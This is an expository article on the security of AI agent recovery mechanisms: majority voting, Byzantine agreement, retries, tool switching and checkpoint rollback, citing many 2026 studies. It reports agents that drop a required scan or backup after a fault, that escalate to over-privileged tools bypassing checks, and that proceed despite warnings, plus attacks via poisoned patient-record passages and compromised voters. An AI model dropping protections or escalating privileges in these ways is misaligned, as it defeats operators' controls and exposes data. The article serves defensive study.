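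Within days of the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would come in whenever a pilot left. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. Critics had objected that the practice kept the door open longer during pilots' breaks and gave more people access to the cockpit.

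## Several agents voting on an answer

Developers can ask several AI agents the same question, or ask one model several times, and use the most common answer. The three processors in a Triconex safety controller vote in a similar way. In the upload example, three agents might each check the report for sensitive information, and the report would be uploaded only if at least two found none.

### How a majority removes errors

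Suppose three agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

or 2.8%. This works only for agents that are usually right. If each errs 60% of the time, a majority of three errs about 65% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the agents are more likely to give.

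Agents may also err together, since they often share training data and always share the question. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, illustrate this with a "common shock". With probability *ρ*, a single random draw determines whether all the agents are right or all are wrong. Otherwise, each succeeds or fails independently. If each agent errs with probability *ε* and the number of agents *N* is odd, the majority errs with probability

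*E*(*N*) = *ρε* + (1 − *ρ*) × *B*(*N*, *ε*)

where *B*(*N*, *ε*) is the chance of a wrong majority among independent agents, such as the 2.8% above. In this model, *ρ* is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. For *ε* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.2, the results are:

| Agents | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
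| 5 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Adding agents shrinks *B* towards zero but leaves *ρε* unchanged, so the error rate never falls below 0.2 × 10% = 2%. The network link shared by the chemical tank's two protections likewise set a lower limit on how often both would fail together.

Anchan and Sen caution that *ρε* is the floor only for this kind of shared cause. With the same error rate and correlation, their general bound allows a floor anywhere from zero to about 10%. In the worst case, every agent is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on a set of hard questions. A large vote then gets those questions wrong almost every time, and does no better overall than a single agent. However, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that majority voting still converges on the right answer, only more slowly, if shared causes never push the agents below even odds of being right. A developer who knows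 only the correlation therefore cannot calculate how well a large vote will do.

### Programs written several times

Software engineers tried this approach long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities, working without contact, each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

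Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of these passed an entry test of 200 cases. On the million random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

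Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared across tools and languages. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

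Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, the worst program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of that 387. Without it, the single-program average drops to about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases because two of their three programs were wrong on the same inputs. That is a failure rate of 0.04% in random testing, but an attacker who knew about the shared bug could submit one of those inputs every time.

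*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reported smaller gains from a broader test, which covered 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. Votes of three achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and votes of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

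No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair reached 97%, while one of its models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that failures could look more varied than they were. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault.

### How alike models' mistakes are

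Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no rule for choosing among the models' answers can exceed that figure. Voting scored 14 percentage points lower because the models with the right answer were often in the minority.

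For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors. A standard formula converts a correlation into an effective number of independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.591, this gives 1.65, so 30 answers were worth fewer than two independent ones.

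A developer can at least measure how much the agents' errors overlap. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models. They estimated how correlated the models' errors were on half the questions and used those estimates to predict how well committees would do on the other half. These predictions were considerably more accurate than ones that assumed the errors were independent.

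Choosing models from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how correlated their errors are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models, and it recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. The paper also cites research in which more capable models made more similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. A developer therefore cannot assume that upgrading the models will make their votes either more or less independent.

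All these correlations come from accidental errors. An attacker can create a much stronger one by showing every voter the same false information.

### One poisoned input for every voter

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested this on two medical systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, in which several agents can discuss a case before deciding. The researchers added one false passage to each patient's record. In one example, a note citing an expert consensus changed the recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medicine to reassurance.

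When the Qwen model answered questions from medical licensing exams, the passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen one in 28.7% of cases with a single agent, 26.8% with MDAgents and 21.7% with MedAgents. With Llama, the rate was 52.2% for a single agent and 60.9% for MDAgents, so the team was easier to mislead than one agent.

Every agent reads the same record, so none has clean information that could lead it to disagree. In MDAgents with Llama, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with the false passage. When they agreed on a wrong answer under attack, it was nearly always the attacker's.

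The arithmetic of voting may partly explain why the two models differed. If a false passage persuades each of three agents 30% of the time, independently, it wins the vote only 22% of the time. If it persuades each agent 70% of the time, it wins 78% of the time. Voting therefore makes a passage less likely to succeed if it persuades each agent less than half the time, and more likely to succeed if it persuades each agent more than half the time. This explanation can only be partial, because the medical agents also discuss cases and the results average eight kinds of attack.

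A separate check worked better than extra agents. When false passages had misled a system, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported each passage. The model rejected 84% to 89% of them. Their defence uses this check to remove unsupported judgements from the record and then lets the system decide again. The defence cut the attack success rate on the exam questions to between 4% and 7%.

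With the defence, an attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The defence relies on the patient's findings being accurate, so it does not protect against a forged laboratory result.

### A minority of compromised voters

Other attackers might control some of the voters but not the material the rest read. Suppose an attacker controls one of three agents and makes it always vote for the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if both other agents are right, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time. The error rate is therefore 19%, almost twice that of a single honest agent. With one compromised agent out of five, the error rate is about 5%, and with two out of five it is about 27%.

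Voting is still much better than relying on one agent that the attacker controls completely. But it also gives the attacker more agents to target, and three voters may do worse than one well-protected agent.

A minority can even win if the software counts votes by comparing text. Honest agents may express the same conclusion in different words and so split their vote, while the attacker's agents repeat one sentence. In *SMSR* (2026), a paper on false entries in agents' memories, such an attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the software compared wording, but only 13.3% when it counted verdicts from the same runs. Over more runs, the second figure rose to 37.8%, still well below the first.

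### Agreement without a trusted counter

The voting described so far relies on a trusted program to count the votes. If the agents have to reach agreement among themselves, a compromised agent can also tell different agents different things. This is called a Byzantine fault. Computer scientists have studied how to reach agreement despite such faults, a problem known as Byzantine agreement, since around 1980.

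Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must agree on whether to upload a report, and one of them is a traitor. Bob tells Alice "upload", but Carol tells Alice that Bob said "stop". Either Bob told Carol something different or Carol is lying, and Alice cannot tell which. If a fourth participant, Dan, also passes on what he heard from Bob, Alice has three versions of Bob's message and can follow the majority. If Carol is the traitor, the majority matches what Bob said. If Bob is the traitor, Alice, Carol and Dan still have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

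In general, *N* participants can be sure of reaching agreement despite *t* traitors only if

*N* ≥ 3*t* + 1

so two traitors require at least seven participants, and three require ten. The rule applies when participants know who sent each message but cannot prove to others what they received. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, stress that above this threshold a suitable procedure exists, but a group of agents will not necessarily follow it. The honest participants may also agree on something false. If they all read the same poisoned record, a perfect agreement procedure can deliver the attacker's answer unanimously.

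### Why the results for AI agents conflict

By this rule, seven agents can tolerate two traitors. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that seven language-model agents could tolerate six. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that agents often failed to agree even when all of them were honest. The two studies set different tasks and meant different things by a bad agent.

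| | Zheng and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions with known answers | Agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, with no right answer |
| Bad agents | Weaker models with the same instructions as the rest | Models with instructions to prevent agreement |
| Success | The group gives the right answer | All honest agents settle on a number that one of them started with |
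| Result | Right on 9 of 10 maths questions with six bad agents out of seven, all connected | 41.6% of runs succeeded with no bad agents, and far fewer with one |

The "malicious" agents in Zheng and colleagues' study ran a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but were not trying to mislead anyone. The honest agent ran GPT-4o mini. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that strong models had answered well and weak models badly. Even so, in the maths test in the table, 63% of the seven agents' initial answers were correct. The one honest agent can account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the "malicious" agents must have been right at least 57% of the time. A weak model may also recognise a correct solution when another agent shows it one. The study is evidence that a group can tolerate weak members, which is useful for reliability, but it did not test whether a group can tolerate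 members that deliberately mislead it.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to agents with higher confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues retested this method with one agent in seven giving wrong answers and claiming complete confidence. In fully connected groups, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on common-sense questions, and from 61.9% to zero on problems from a mathematics competition.

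Lee and colleagues then had each agent score the answers it received, ignoring the senders' claims, and discard some of the worst. With this change, accuracy stayed at 69.5% on the common-sense questions and fell only from 61.4% to 58.6% on the competition problems. In another test, the method withstood three liars out of seven agents, more than the classical rule allows. Most of the honest agents, which ran GPT-5.6, were still right on 93% of questions. But a capable model could check the answers to these questions, and the liars used only one strategy.

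The number game has no right answer, so an agent cannot use its knowledge to decide whom to believe. The larger of Berdoz and colleagues' two models succeeded in 67% of runs without traitors, and the smaller in 16%. Just mentioning that traitors might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75% to 59%. When traitors took part, the group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. An attacker could therefore more easily prevent these groups from reaching a decision than control what they decided. These traitors were weaker than those in the classical theory because they had to send everyone the same message.

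Anand and Pappas found a partial remedy using a similar game with 15 honest agents, which ran a small Llama model. The agents often failed to agree, even when there were few enough traitors for the classical rule to guarantee that a procedure for reaching agreement exists. The researchers then added a conventional filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, as many from each end as there were traitors. Agreement rose to almost 100% and stayed there even when there were more traitors than the rule allows.

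This is consistent with the rule that, beyond the limit, some attacker can defeat any procedure. Anand and Pappas's traitors had no information about the filter and pushed for extreme numbers, which it removes. An adaptive attacker could propose numbers within the honest range. The filter also requires answers that can be sorted from low to high, so it would not work directly on a diagnosis or a plan.

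### When voting reinforces security

Voting improves security when an attacker can reach only a minority of the agents and the rest are right often enough to outvote that minority. The agents also need separate sources of information, and the count must not depend on their self-reported confidence. If the agents have to agree among themselves, agreement is guaranteed only if fewer than a third are compromised and software makes the agents follow a suitable procedure.

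If all the voters read the same untrusted document, the benefit of voting depends on security, because the result is only as trustworthy as the document. Voting can even make the system less secure, as it did with Llama, when an injection persuades most of the voters. Having three language models check the same report before an upload may therefore protect the upload less well than using one model and a conventional scanner, which searches for patterns such as card numbers and does not follow instructions in the text.

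## Retrying and finding another route after an error

A conventional scanner can also break down. When a tool call fails, an agent can retry it, switch to a tool that does a similar job, replan (work out different steps towards the same goal), or stop and tell the user.

Retrying helps with temporary faults. If a scanner fails 10% of the time, and each failure is independent of the last, the first attempt and three retries all fail only 0.1⁴ of the time, or once in 10,000. Retrying doesn't fix a lasting fault such as a missing file. *ChromaFlow* (2026) points out that retrying then uses up time and money without giving the model any new information.

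A timeout is harder to interpret, because the agent does not know whether the tool acted before the connection failed. Retrying a payment may pay the bill twice, and giving up may leave it unpaid. Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, but the agent has to reuse the right key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) tested this in *RetryBench* by adding a second key to the tool's description. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the right key every time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends relying less on the model by having software check the outside system before it permits a retry.

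### Restoring the task without the protection

When the scanner in the upload example fails, the agent can switch to a second scanner and still upload the file with the protection of a scan. If it switches to a second upload tool instead, it can finish the upload but loses that protection.

The order of the steps can matter as much as the choice of tool. In another example from Ma and colleagues, an agent is supposed to back up a file before changing it, but the backup service fails. If the agent changes the file first and copies it afterwards, it has completed both steps and produced a backup file, but the original contents are lost.

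An attacker may be able to cause such a failure without breaking into the protective service. If the scanner shares a request limit with other applications, someone who controls one of them could use up the limit. Scans would then fail while the upload service kept working.

### Random faults and targeted faults

Ma and colleagues measured how often agents drop a protection in this way. They tested seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 12 kinds of task, four each of file changes, uploads and database queries. Every task required a protection, such as a backup, a scan or an access check. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged the results from the files, uploads and queries themselves, not from what the agents reported.

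| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 251 | 33.5% | None |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

The agents left out the protection in a third of runs even when everything worked. Excluding losses that followed a fault, the three conditions had 84, 83 and 82 unprotected runs. This baseline was therefore almost constant, and the added faults account for the other unprotected runs.

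This experiment used the same models and tasks in each condition and mainly changed where the faults fell. An engineer injecting random faults would have seen agents lose their protection 3.6% of the time, while an attacker who could aim the faults would have caused that loss four and a half times as often. Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still finished the task, so scoring fault robustness by completed tasks would have counted most of them as good recoveries.

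The comparison does not establish that agents handle a broken scanner worse than other broken tools. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that agents did not encounter faults equally often in the two conditions, which contributed to the difference. Whether agents handle a fault worse or just encounter it more often matters to a developer deciding what to fix, but it matters less to an attacker, whose advantage is being able to place the fault where the agent will encounter it.

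The averages also hide large differences between models. Faults in the protective step raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault, but it had worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs.

In a follow-up with four of the models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how long the fault lasted and how clearly the agent learned of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost its protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Better information did not reliably help. In 68 runs, a verification tool correctly reported to the agent that the protection was missing, and the agent still planned to go ahead. Every loss followed a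 new decision by the model after the failure, so none came from an upload that was already under way when the agent learned of the problem.

These numbers don't measure how likely such an attack is. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, in local test tools, so nobody had to find a way to disable a real scanner. The protections were also only steps in a procedure that the agent was supposed to follow. If the upload service had rejected unscanned files, for example, no report could have gone out without a scan. Several of the models were old by late 2026, and the tests did not include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

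### Reaching for a more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each, any of which could do the job. Three tools had ordinary permissions, and the other three had more than the task needed, such as one that wrote directly to a staff database and bypassed the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

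Six of the 11 models turned to a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 was among the more careful ones, but it chose powerful tools more often as errors accumulated. It chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training one small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests made it far less willing to do harm on request, but its rate of early escalation to powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%.

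A follow-up in October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), compared runs with and without the errors. The Qwen3-8B model used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when nothing failed, but it escalated early in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed once. Those tools always worked on the second call, so a plain retry would have been enough.

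Parkinson and colleagues then tried labelling each tool with its level of privilege. This reduced early escalation, but most models still escalated after trying all three ordinary tools once. Telling models to retry at the same level of privilege before escalating helped more, and combining the instruction with the labels worked best for most models. The combination raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so it seldom escalated but completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

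Neither study included an attacker, but anyone able to cause a brief outage could set off the same escalation. The results also suggest that retrying the same tool is a safer first response than switching to another, because the permissions and checks stay the same.

### Attaching the protection to the effect

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose ARGUS, a system that places conditions on the effect of an agent's actions rather than requiring particular steps. A report may leave the organisation only if its current contents have passed a scan and someone has authorised the destination, whichever tools the agent used.

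Software outside the model keeps track of these conditions. Let *O* be the set of conditions that the operator's rules place on an action, and *E* the trusted evidence collected so far. The unmet conditions are

*U* = {conditions in *O* that *E* does not currently satisfy}

and the action may go ahead only if *U* is empty. When the scanner fails, it adds nothing to *E*, so the scan stays in *U*. Switching to another upload tool does not help, because *O* depends on what the action does and not on which tool does it. Evidence that the agent already has, such as a valid authorisation, remains good.

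The evidence applies only to the file's exact contents and one destination. If the agent edits the report after scanning it, the scan no longer counts. Before trying a new series of steps, an agent can submit it to a validator, which runs the steps on copies and rejects a plan that, for example, makes the backup after the change. A reference monitor then checks the conditions again right before each real action, since a file or permission may have changed in the meantime.

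Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS with four models on the same 12 kinds of task, with and without faults in the protective service. They compared no enforcement, a gate that only blocked unsafe actions, and a gate that also told the agent which conditions were unmet and how to satisfy them. No agent lost its protection in the 576 runs with either gate, and all 97 violations occurred in the 288 runs without a gate.

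Enforcement reduced the number of tasks completed, and guidance partly reversed this. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, but 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly everything with blocking alone, and guidance helped Qwen Plus only slightly. Completion rates without enforcement are a poor baseline because they include tasks completed unsafely. Without enforcement, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 of them with the protection in place.

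Most of the benefit seems to come from the clearer feedback, not the validator. The agents got approval for only 23 plans in the whole experiment and carried out 21 of them. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a gate with informative error messages, which is much simpler to build.

The absence of violations is less impressive than it looks, because Ma and colleagues say a correctly placed gate should produce that result. The gate protects only actions that pass through it, so one forgotten upload tool would leave a way around it. It also depends on the accuracy of the conditions it checks. If the scanner wrongly marks a report as clean, the gate will let the report out.

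In a further test, the researchers scripted 112 actions whose authorisation had expired, changed or become impossible to check after the agent made its plan. The original version allowed all 112 because it relied on the permission that was valid at the start. A version that checked the operator's system again at the time of each action rejected them all.

An attacker who disables the scanner can still stop work, as with any control that fails closed. Guidance limits the damage only if there is another legitimate way to satisfy the condition, such as a second scanner with its own quota.

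### Repetition without a limit

Retrying keeps the protections in place, but an agent that never stops retrying causes a different problem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a search of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling models or tools with nothing effective to stop it. The researchers' software flagged 74 possible loops. They then read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

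All 68 lacked a firm limit on the repeated steps. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry that could go on forever. LiteRAG, for example, keeps asking the model for a plan until it receives one it can read and accept, with no limit on attempts. Another 16 cases involved tool calls that could repeat without limit. In one of these, an assistant published by NVIDIA asks the model again whenever the answer is empty or malformed. Each attempt adds a message to the conversation, and the program sends the whole conversation back to the model.

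Costs then grow faster than the number of attempts. If the first request contains *c* tokens and each attempt adds *k* more, *n* attempts use

*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. With *c* = 2,000 and *k* = 500, ten attempts use 42,500 tokens and 100 attempts use about 2.7 million. That is ten times as many attempts for 63 times as many tokens.

Many of these programs can exit the loop, for example when the model stops calling tools. Hou and colleagues do not count this as a limit, because whether the loop ends depends on the model's output. Their threat model includes an outsider who can submit ordinary requests or documents but cannot change the program, and this person may be able to trigger the errors or tool calls that keep the agent running. A limit can also be in the wrong place. Limiting an inner agent to ten turns does not limit the total number of turns if an outer loop can restart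 it indefinitely.

The 47 projects are under 1% of those examined, but the researchers found seven more cases that their software had missed, so the true number is higher. They did not run or attack the programs, so the study shows only that the loops are possible.

Runaway costs have happened by accident. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports between 2023 and 2026. In one, a user reported losing about $2,150. Retry loops are the largest group in the full catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, although two people classifying the same entries often disagreed about the cause. The problem recurs across many agent frameworks, but the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common it is because Khan deliberately searched for failures.

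Retries can overload other services as well. Suppose that each service in a chain of *d* retries the next one up to *n* times, and each attempt fails with probability *p*. According to *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), the load on the last service grows by a factor of at most

((1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − *p*))ᵈ

If three services in a chain each allow three retries and 1% of attempts fail, retries multiply the number of requests by only about 1.03. If every attempt fails, each service makes four attempts for every request it receives, and the multiplier rises to 4³ = 64. Tests under normal conditions would not reveal this increase, and an attacker who can make the last service fail can use it to turn a small disruption into a large one.

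### What a limit should count

A step limit is easy to set, but it does not cap the cost, because some steps use far more tokens than others. In Khan's tests, spending went well over the intended amount despite step limits. A spending cap that blocks a call before it is made limits the loss whether a bug, a model error or an attacker started the loop. The cap must also work when agents run in parallel. When several agents drew on one budget without coordination, they overspent in all 30 runs, because each could check the balance before the others had paid. A counter that made them take turns prevented this in all 30.

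Stopping at the first error would save the most money, but it would discard useful work and let an attacker halt the agent with a single error. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the operator sets a total budget for each task and reserves part of it for recovery. If the total is 500,000 tokens and the reserve is 20%, all recovery attempts together can use 100,000. Restarting the agent or renaming a step does not refill the reserve, because otherwise an attacker could keep interrupting the agent and get a fresh budget each time.

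Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service and similar tasks, including an attack that caused up to four false timeouts per task. At the highest level of this attack, the system used only 5.1% fewer tokens than an agent without the budget, and finished 48% of tasks compared with 43%. An attack that stops after four errors leaves few tokens to save, so this was a weak test of protection against endless loops. Against a different attack, which returned enormous tool outputs, the system used 77% fewer tokens.

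The reserve made a bigger difference to the number of tasks completed. Averaged over all levels of the timeout attack, the system finished 55% of tasks with the reserve and 31% without it, compared with 76% when nobody was attacking. The budget therefore protects the operator's money better than it protects the service. It also applies to one task at a time, so the operator needs a separate limit for attackers who can start many tasks.

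### Conflict, dependence and reinforcement

Limits on retries and spending also improve security, because the same cap limits the damage from a bug or a deliberate attempt to run up costs. Unlike most reliability controls, they need little change to be useful against an attacker, provided they cover the whole loop and nothing the agent does can reset them.

Switching tools and replanning conflict with security if a protection, such as a scan before an upload, is only one of the steps in the agent's plan. When the scanner breaks, an agent that is better at getting round obstacles is more likely to bypass it. A retry limit can make this happen sooner, because an agent that isn't allowed to retry the scanner has a reason to look for another way to upload.

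With a gate on the upload itself, the security of the recovery depends on the gate and no longer on the agent's judgement. The agent can then search freely for another route. The conflict remains only when no permitted route exists and the agent has to leave the report where it is.

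## Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

An agent with no permitted way forward can also return to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of some of a system's state. A rollback restores that copy so work can continue from there. Checkpoints let a long-running agent resume after a crash instead of starting again, and they let a user undo a bad edit.

Many agent products offer checkpoints, but rollback is rare in the research. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, permissions or other state between tasks. They estimate that 27 of these works offer any rollback. That count combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Undoing an outside effect is the rarest, and restoring the agent's own state can't achieve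 it.

### What a checkpoint covers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and found three scopes in use.

| Scope | What a rollback restores | What it leaves alone | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Conversation, task progress, intermediate results | Files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, files outside the project | Hermes, Cline |
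| Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs in an isolated environment | Everything outside that environment | E2B |

Restoring a checkpoint often undoes less than the name suggests. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, but it can't undo file changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents. *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a similar feature in Google's Agent Development Kit. It restores the session but not data shared across a user's sessions, and it leaves the developer to restore any outside systems.

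Rewinding an agent's conversation can appear to undo more than it does. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing messages from the prompt does not reverse a file write or a request the agent has already sent. Restoring only the files is also incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that agents that reset their files with the version-control tool Git lose running programs, such as a debugging session.

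Even a snapshot of the whole machine may miss state that affects the agent, because the language model usually runs on a different machine. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that text removed from the conversation by a correct rollback can still influence the model through a cache on the model's server. This happens only if the server reuses the old session's cache. Ordinary caches that match on exact content are not affected.

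### A genuine approval for the wrong file

Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to remove malware from a software project before release. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the cleaned project and records that it passed. After a later failure, a rollback restores the files from before the cleanup but leaves the scan record in place. The agent may now release the malware as verified software. The scan was genuine and the files are an exact copy of the checkpoint, but the scan never covered those files.

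Their model explains how this can happen. After a rollback, the agent continues from a combination of three things:

(*S*, *U*, *W*)

*S* is the restored state, as it was when the checkpoint was made. *U* is the rest of the agent's internal state, which may be current, out of date or rebuilt from scratch. *W* is the outside world as it is now, including bank accounts, mailboxes and other people's decisions. In the malware example, *S* contains the infected files and *U* contains the scan result.

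The decisions, assumptions and effects carried across a rollback may each be correct, but form a combination that could never have arisen in an uninterrupted run. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution continuity" for the requirement that they still fit together as they would in such a run, and identify five ways of breaking it.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint leaves out internal state that the agent needs. | A crash resets a file to its original template, but the record that the agent validated it survives. |
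| Inconsistent checkpoint | The restored parts come from different moments. | Test results from after a repair return alongside the code from before it. |
| External mismatch | A restored assumption is no longer true of the outside world. | An old recipient list returns, and a former employee receives confidential documents. |
| Divergent replay | A repeated step has a different result, which earlier decisions did not take into account. | A random selection of tests finds a defect, but a second selection misses it. |
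| Unrecorded effect | An action has taken effect outside, but the restored agent has no record of it. | The agent creates a second access credential, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it. |

None of these examples requires an attacker. The malware case would be harmless if the scan result applied only to the exact contents scanned, as in the upload gate that Ma and colleagues propose, because the restored files would then need a new scan.

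### How often restores break continuity

Wu and colleagues measured these failures on 347 traces from two benchmarks, which cover tasks such as programming, system configuration and database queries. They ran the tasks on five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and checked whether a failure occurred. The table shows the percentage of each system's 347 executions in which a failure occurred.

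| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B avoided the first two failures because it captures files, memory and running programs at the same moment. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own progress but not the files. Hermes and Cline save files, so they must also keep them consistent with the conversation. Hermes rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline lets the user restore files and task history separately. Capturing more state helped inside the machine, but in half of E2B's runs the agent still acted differently when it repeated its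 work.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking, since the systems create checkpoints at different times. CrewAI, for instance, had no external mismatches because its checkpoints came before the agent relied on anything external. Unrecorded effects were rare largely because few of the tasks sent messages or made payments, so an agent that does office work could have many more of them.

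The figures also include many ordinary reliability problems, because Wu and colleagues counted state as "security-relevant" if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. To test whether attackers could exploit the failures, they built an attack for each of 30 sampled failures, assuming that the attacker could supply a malicious Skill, and all 30 attacks succeeded.

One source of external mismatch is simple to reduce. The agents' saved state contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on context, including 222 uses of "now", which refers to a different time after a rollback. Saving the actual time, file version or account name instead would avoid this.

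### Payments that happen twice

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied unrecorded effects more closely. They ran Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and connected it to simulated services, including a bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already received. The agent carried out an irreversible action twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one.

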